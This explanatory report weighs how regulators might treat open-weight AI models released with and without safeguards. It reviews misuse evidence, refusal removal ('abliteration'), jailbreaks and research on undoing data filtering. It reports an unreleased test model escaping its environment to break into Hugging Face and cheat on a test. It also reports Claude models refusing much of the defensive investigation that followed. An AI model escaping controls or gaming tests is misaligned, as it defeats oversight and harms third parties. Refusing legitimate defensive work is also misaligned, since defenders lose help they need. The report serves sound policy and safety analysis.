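# How regulators could treat open-weight AI models released with and without safeguards

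## What is an open-weight model, and what safeguards can it carry?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be downloaded by anyone. Users can then run the model on their own computers, study it and change it. With a service such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the model on its servers and users send it requests over the internet. Most of the protections that AI companies use against serious misuse run on those servers, so they do not cover a downloaded model. Developers can still build some protection into the model itself or into the way they release it, and they differ widely in how much they do.

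### Weights, training and degrees of openness

A modern language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of small connected units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine what the model produces for a given input. During training, software sets the weights by giving the network an example, measuring how far its output misses, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model is in effect a very large file of numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which announces the American start-up's first open-weight model, gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time.

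The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train models in stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces most of the model's knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to adapt it to a task or a style of behaviour. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a developer might fine-tune one to decline requests for help with weapons.

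Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing one costs far less. Anyone who has the weights can therefore modify the model without paying to build it. This makes open weights useful to people with little money, but it also lets someone fine-tune a model to remove its refusals.

People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and broad permission to use, study, modify and share it. Most open-weight developers publish the weights but not the training data or code. An outsider can therefore run and alter the model but can't rebuild it or see directly what went into it, which matters when a developer says it left dangerous material out. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from most closed to most open. The first four are models that nobody outside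 the company can use, models available through an app, models available through a programming interface (API), and models that can also be fine-tuned through an API. Downloadable weights are the fifth. The sixth and seventh add the data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth level and none at the seventh.

Licences vary too, even among models at the same level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model releases, lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 as open weights with unrestricted use. It lists Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open weights with restricted use. These restrictions are purely legal, so the model works just as well for someone who ignores them.

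### What disappears on download

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to help break into a company's network. The provider may have checked that person's identity before opening the account. A content filter, usually a separate, smaller model, may block the request before the main model receives it, and another may block the answer. The provider can keep records, search them for patterns of abuse and ban the account. If a new trick gets past these safeguards, the provider can change the filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the new version. As a last resort, the provider can switch the model off.

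The developer can do none of this with a downloaded model, because the user controls the machine and the developer doesn't know what happens on it. Some developers publish content filters alongside their weights. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says such filters have some value against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as a part that other companies can build into their products. But whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter, and whether to add the hidden marks that hosted services can put in AI-generated images or text so that others can recognise them.

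The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month.

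Developers also lose information when they release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that developers can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. They therefore have less information to use when designing protections for the next model.

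None of this makes hosted models safe. Users regularly get around their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safety training through the provider's own fine-tuning service. Hosted and open-weight models differ in what the developer can do once it learns of the problem. A developer can also release a model in both forms. Moonshot, for instance, sells access to a hosted copy of a model whose weights it also publishes. However carefully it guards the hosted copy, someone with bad intentions will presumably use the published weights instead.

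### The safeguards that can remain

Once server-side protections are out of the picture, three kinds of safeguard are left.

A developer can use data filtering to try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Before pretraining, the developer removes documents on a chosen topic, such as methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. If the filter was badly designed, the developer may find out only at the end of a long and costly training run.

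Alternatively, the developer can modify a model that has already learned the material. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. Tamper-resistant training methods aim to make either change hard to reverse with later fine-tuning.

The remaining option is to attach conditions to the release without changing the weights. A licence can forbid certain uses and gives the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks it, provided the developer can find them. Staged release widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a hosted service to public weights, so that the developer can find problems while it can still act on them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the principle as choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each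 step.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 roughly this way. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there, the company cited the risk of harmful use and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then offered broader access and the API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also went through two steps. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that it appeared on the company's API on 23 October with a promise of full weights by 4 November. The twelve-day gap may serve safety testing, marketing, or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the sequence alone. In either case, once the weights are out, the staging protects people only through what the developer fixed, or others prepared for, in the meantime.

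### The question for regulators

Regulators could consider whether developers who take very different precautions should face the same rules. One developer might filter hazardous biology out of its training data, then hire people to try to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. Another might publish a fully capable model whose safeguards, if it has any, could be removed in an afternoon.

Open-weight models can be released with or without safeguards, and a rule written around the term "open-weight" covers both equally. Most policy debate has also been framed around that term. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a choice between special requirements for some open-weight models, such as more rigorous testing before release, and special exemptions, such as relief from reporting duties. A two-track regime would instead base the duties on the safeguards, with lighter duties for developers who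 can show that their safeguards work. Its advantage is that it ties the burden to what an attacker could get out of the weights. But someone would have to judge whether each safeguard works, and if they got it wrong, the law could reward a developer for a safeguard that doesn't.

"With safeguards" and "without safeguards" are two ends of a range, and real models fall in between. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is near the bottom. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that the non-profit SaferAI set it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is only slightly higher. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that it occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got round this by asking again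 a few times. V4-Pro technically has a safeguard, but it would be odd to give its developer legal credit for it. OpenAI did considerably more with gpt-oss. Before release, it fine-tuned the model to be harmful and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo even the strongest safeguards on any model, so developers can at most make removal burdensome. If that is right, the strength of a safeguard depends on how much data, computing power and skill it takes to remove, and lawmakers would have to set the minimum.

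A description of a safeguard would also have to specify which users it stops. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of user: ordinary people who never touch the weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A safeguard might stop the first two completely. But a professional team can remove it, and if anyone able to do so publishes the altered model, an ordinary user only has to download it.

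A single model can also have stronger safeguards against some dangers than others. A developer that filters out hazardous biology may leave hacking skills intact, perhaps on purpose, since the knowledge needed to attack a network overlaps heavily with that needed to defend it. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a release is unmitigated for a particular misuse than whether it is unmitigated in general.

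### Who publishes weights in late 2026, and how far they trail

Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest overall, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published capable ones. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. At launch, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with the leading Chinese models, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. Some companies publish the weights of some models but not others. Meta, for example, offered the original Muse Spark only through an API.

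*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It uses a general index of model capability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives similar earlier estimates of about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

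For hacking, where the consequences of misuse are more immediate, the lag seems to be longer. In mid-2026 tests, AISI measured it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so that estimate may already be out of date.

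The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from some time after January 2025, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One possible reason is that public questions get into training data and inflate scores. The gap also varies widely among current public tests. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on a software engineering test, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). But it scored only 35.7 on a test of scientific computing work, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2) and GPT-6 Astra (67.9).

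AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On these figures, they have between three and seven months for most purposes, though the lag could lengthen. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

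## What are the risks and benefits of releasing weights?

Releasing weights lets many more people run, study and adapt a model, including people who want to do harm with it. The use of released models to make sexual images of real people and children is well documented. The evidence on hacking consists of some documented cases and many test results. The worry about biological weapons rests on tests and forecasts.

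### How to measure the added risk

An open-weight model can explain how to pick a lock, but people can already find instructions with a search engine. Regulators therefore need to know a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues presented a framework for assessing marginal risk in 2024, and NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, used the idea in its review of open weights.

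To estimate the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights, an analyst starts with a specific threat, such as an amateur criminal breaking into a hospital's network. The analyst then establishes the baseline, which is what this person could already do with hosted AI services, older open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools. Defences such as security updates and offline backups also matter, because extra skill does little damage if the hospital can block the attack or recover quickly. The marginal risk is the harm the release would add to the baseline, given those defences.

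NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from comparable closed models, from other technology and smaller AI models, and from weights already in circulation. This helps lawmakers avoid treating an open-weight model more harshly than an equally dangerous alternative. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another. It also concedes that the evidence tends to come late. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may prove a model dangerous only once nobody can withdraw it.

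Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% over its previous level. No single increase would alarm a regulator, but ten would raise the chance by 63%. Comparing each model with the weights already in circulation hides this cumulative increase, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A regulator could instead compare each model with the weights available on a fixed date, or set a ceiling on total risk. Either method would account for earlier increases, but the developer of the tenth model might then be held responsible for risk added by the previous nine.

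### Sexual images of real people and children

Before 2022, faking a convincing nude photograph of someone took skill with editing software, or patience with early AI generators that often produced obvious fakes. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Users could soon teach such a model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs, using a technique called DreamBooth. Others retrained the models on pornography and built them into simple "nudifier" apps. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of abuse mainly to a small number of poorly safeguarded open-weight models, and know of no comparable large-scale abuse of OpenAI's hosted DALL-E 2.

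Reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI have grown quickly. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 such reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover all generative AI, not just open-weight models, and include exploitation other than imagery, such as AI-written guides to grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported a 26,362% rise between 2024 and 2025 in the photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse that it found, though a percentage that large must start from a very small number.

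To see which video models people use, Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular open-weight model families. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the results for pornographic models and 41% of the results for other models on Civitai, a site for sharing modified models, and an archive of it. Its dominance among pornographic models therefore partly reflects its general popularity. Popularity isn't the only factor, since Mochi 1 had 14% of the non-pornographic results but under 1% of the pornographic ones. The counts are an indirect measure because they include legal pornography and leave out closed models.

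Safeguards in the weights could probably prevent much of this harm. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off. A model that had never learned from explicit images would take more work to misuse, and many users of nudifier apps don't have the technical skill to do that work. They could still download a version that someone else had altered, so Kamachee and colleagues also want sites such as Civitai to remove models designed for abuse. They argue that making misuse harder reduces harm even if determined people still manage it.

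### Hacking

In *BOSSAI*, the security company Acronis described in November 2026 how an attacker used open-weight models in real break-ins. According to Acronis, one person based in Taiwan ran twelve AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, broke into universities and emergency services, and stole medical data. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and lectured the attacker about the law. The attacker then locally ran "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their refusals. These were less effective and made many mistakes.

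The case supports both sides. Refusals helped somewhat by forcing the attacker to use worse tools. But the open weights provided a way around the refusals, and the worse tools may still have been good enough to steal patient records.

Many attackers don't need open weights. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. These are hosted products with safeguards, so their misuse belongs in the baseline against which the risk of open weights is measured. The analysis concerns cloud-based AI, so it can't be used to estimate how many other attackers prefer local models. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and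 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Tests show that the best open-weight models are now dangerous when used by skilled or patient people. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. They gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the published fixes for the web browser Firefox and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attack would have stolen a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page, even if they didn't click on anything.

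Each Firefox attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers had spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including the test environment. They spent roughly another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack. A newcomer with $1,000 would therefore struggle to repeat the result from scratch, but a criminal group could spread the set-up cost over many victims.

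In July, AISI left open whether open-weight models would match the leap in hacking ability that closed models made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that one open-weight model now has. AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated corporate networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. The model did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the testers encountered no refusals.

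Forecasts of what would follow the release of a model's weights have been hard to check. When Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little seemed to have changed. "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, followed. Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is "nervous about it", and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for what is coming.

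Neither the quiet month nor the busy October is strong evidence either way. Attackers may need more than a month to put a new tool to use, and a wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding vulnerabilities first. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, a hacker would still have to get people to visit the page containing it.

Safeguards in the weights look less promising here than for images, because attack and defence overlap. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without any stated bad intent. Ament and colleagues also triggered no safeguards when they presented their Firefox work as a security exercise.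 Even refusals that nobody could remove would mainly stop people who state a criminal purpose.

Developers could make refusals broader or try to remove hacking skill altogether, but either change would probably make the model less useful to programmers and security staff. Safeguards can still be improved within those limits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they compared a model anyone can modify with a hosted service that has protections outside the model. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 in stages, holding back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*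 (2026).

### Biological weapons

The fear in biology is that a model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. With open weights, that person could remove any refusals and get this help in private.

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, according to Bengio and colleagues. Failing to rule out such help doesn't show that the models provide it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, answered sensitive biology questions far more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong protocol wouldn't help an attacker succeed, and even with a correct one, the attacker would still need materials and practical skill to do the laboratory work.

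Any estimate of marginal risk should also account for physical defences. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can watch for outbreaks and stockpile medicines. These defences would matter less if future models could help people avoid screening or work from common materials.

The evidence is thin, but safeguards in the weights may do the most good in biology. Most people who use a chatbot or coding assistant will never need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, so they lose little if that knowledge is removed. The attacker of concern is also a novice, who may not know how to restore the knowledge or tell whether the restored model is correct. These safeguards only work if the attacker can't download an equally capable model that still has the knowledge, so one release without them could undo much of the benefit of several careful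 releases.

### What people gain from open weights

The benefits are easier to observe, though few people have measured them. Small groups can adapt a leading model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires direct access to the weights. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. It can also keep using the version it has tested, whereas a hosted provider may change or withdraw a model.

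Running a model locally also avoids delays and network failures. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant server to respond.

Open-weight models can compete on price. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress in the test, so the models are not perfect substitutes. Still, the saving could decide whether a small business with a simple task uses AI at all, although attackers would benefit from the lower prices too.

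The best-known example of defensive use comes from July 2026. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes how OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards off when the model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but they refused much of the work, apparently because analysing an attack looks a lot like launching one. Investigators made progress after switching to a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders.

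Most of these benefits don't depend on dangerous knowledge. A hospital's note-taking model or a drone's navigation system would work just as well if its developer had filtered out explicit images or material on making pathogens. The main exceptions are security work and some biological research, which need knowledge that attackers also want. A rule that favours safeguarded releases would therefore let most users of open weights keep the benefits they have now.

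### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 200 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Lambert's newsletter, but not Anthropic.

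The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also say that openness helps safety, since many outside researchers can examine a model, find flaws and develop safeguards. Closed models, they add, can fail in ways outsiders never see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask policymakers to fund shared computing and data and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter does not distinguish between releases with and without safeguards.

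Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the people likely to commit attacks, since they are not legitimate businesses. But he regards open-weight models as potentially riskier than closed ones because developers lose control of them.

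Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the model's own tendency to misbehave. To be effective they would have to be global, and Amodei thinks China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. (Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and on "distillation", which here means training a model on the outputs of a rival's.)

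Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and worries most about biology. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Producing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines.

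Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many signatories sell open ones or the chips and cloud services that run them. Their practical disagreement is about when to act. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall. But released weights can't be recalled once harm has been demonstrated. Testing before release avoids this problem, but it can't do everything Amodei asks of it. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but they can't settle whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, because that also depends on how quickly people respond. Ament and colleagues built working attacks on a major browser and still declined to say which side open weights favour overall.

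### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The argument that defenders need the same tools as attackers hardly applies to sexual images. Owning the same generator doesn't help a student whose classmates have faked a nude photo of them. Access to the weights might help researchers build detectors, but these work only once the image exists. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions this harm, although it has the longest record.

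The signatories' case is much stronger for hacking. In the Hugging Face investigation, a defender did need an open-weight model, and repairing a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who installs the update. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further, saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next Web reports. The patch gap is one reason for caution. A fix protects only the users who have received it, and it may show attackers where the flaw is before everyone else gets the fix.

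Defenders can also get help without open weights. Anthropic gave selected security teams early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But such a programme depends on the developer choosing the right people, and a small organisation may not have access when someone breaks in. For hacking, the balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on how fast defenders can install fixes and whether they can get capable models when they need them. The signatories have shown that open weights can help defenders, but they have not shown that defenders gain more than attackers.

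Releasing weights allows public scrutiny, which can improve safety, but only partly. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, without relying on Z.ai. However, finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Amodei's doubts are most convincing in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Most of the scientists who do this work belong to laboratories and health agencies that a developer could vet and give a capable model without publishing the weights. A drawback is that vetting might well favour institutions in rich countries.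 It would still be easier to organise than vetting everyone who defends against hacking, since almost anyone with a computer may need to defend it.

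## How well does filtering the training data work?

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain how, however someone phrases the question, so an attacker has to teach it first. In experiments with small language models, filtering has usually been harder to undo than safeguards added after training, and it has placed little burden on developers. The results are less reassuring when attackers retrain the model at length or give it the missing information. Researchers have very little evidence on whether filtering works for hacking skills. In October 2026, a group of researchers disputed whether the missing knowledge explains filtering's resistance to being undone at all.

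### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

The filter had two stages. First, a program checked every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". The team had built the list by using Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two listed terms and went straight into the training data. This check took almost no computing power. Next, a small AI classifier scored the remaining documents for hazardous content, and the team removed those above a set threshold. Because the classifier read so few documents, it used an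 estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The team also tried skipping the classifier and deleting everything the word list flagged. This "strong" filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Both filters removed a good deal of harmless science along with the hazardous material, because the researchers preferred deleting too much to missing something.

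Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The researchers trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and didn't try to compete with the best models of that size. The test measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. Its questions are fairly harmless, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, but someone who can answer them is closer to knowing the dangerous parts.

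WMDP-Bio has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model is never shown the options together, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but slightly better than models treated with "circuit breaking", which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

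### Putting the knowledge back

To simulate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same threat-related documents that had supplied the word list. They went through the documents twice, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. At the end, the filtered models still scored far below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so the researchers estimated the improvement at more than tenfold.

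Filtering also held up better under harmless fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering remained as effective as before. This matters for open-weight models because many people fine-tune them for innocent reasons and then share the result. If fine-tuning accidentally removed a safeguard, unsafe copies would circulate without anyone intending harm.

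In absolute terms, though, the attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

They expect data to be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and documents that would help to make a weapon should be more difficult to find than harmless substitutes. This is plausible but untested. The $200,000 also paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. An attacker could also use a similar filter to search public text and keep whatever it flags. The novice of most concern in biology might struggle to judge the results, but a trained biologist probably wouldn't.

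### Information supplied at the time of use

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information supplied in a prompt. If someone pastes in a scientific paper on a filtered topic and asks what it means, the model may be able to explain it well, because it has still learned English, general science and how to follow an argument.

O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models did poorly on their own but well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this improvement, because it interferes with how a model handles the subject even when the text is supplied. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts.

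How much this weakness matters depends on where the information comes from. The researchers point out that if a search engine can find a paper, the attacker could have read it without any AI model. But a novice might not understand the paper, and a model that can explain technical language, compare several papers and notice a missing step might help considerably, even if every fact came from a public source. The 1,000 questions don't measure this help, because the team designed them to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

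This weakness has probably become more important since 2025. The *Deep Ignorance* models could only answer single questions, whereas people now use open-weight models as agents that search the web and work through long tasks. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. However, users can remove most of those other defences from a model they have downloaded.

### Does the missing knowledge explain the resistance?

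Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the results in *Deep Ignorance* depend on an arbitrary choice in how the model stores its weights.

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which multiplies two sets of numbers, known as queries and keys, to work out how much each word should draw on the words around it. If someone multiplies all the weights that produce queries by 8 and divides all the weights that produce keys by 8, the changes cancel out and the model gives the same answers as before. But under plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, each training step now has 64 times less effect on the query weights and 64 times more on the key weights.

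Rosati and colleagues rescaled the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in this way. The rescaling takes a single pass over the weights and needs no extra data. They then fine-tuned the model on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. It reached 69.3% accuracy on its training questions, compared with 58.5% for the same model without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

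The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorisation. On questions the models had not trained on, the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3%, and the rescaled filtered model 54.0%. Rescaling closed a bit more than half of the gap, though this is uncertain because there were only three runs of each model. The comparison was also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model to speed up its training but left the unfiltered one in its original form. A real attacker would choose the fastest scaling for whichever model they had. The attack was also short, at 293 steps compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*.

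The mathematical argument from Rosati and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They show that even a proof that a model's weights contain no information about the removed documents would not guarantee a minimum number of steps to restore the ability, so it could not certify the model as safe. They construct a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers and still recovers them in one step. A developer could also rescale an unfiltered model so that it looked resistant in a careless test, and an attacker could reverse the change with virtually no effort. A regulator therefore couldn't infer tamper resistance from filtering, however thorough, and would need someone to attack the model, with rescaling among the permitted methods.

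### Finer filters and larger models

*Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, while Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, partly because models can learn from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. Filtering whole documents means either keeping such passages or deleting a lot of harmless text along with them.

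Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model, it would need about one-thirtieth as much as that model used with document filtering, and one seven-thousandth as much with token filtering. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but none in more distant subjects.

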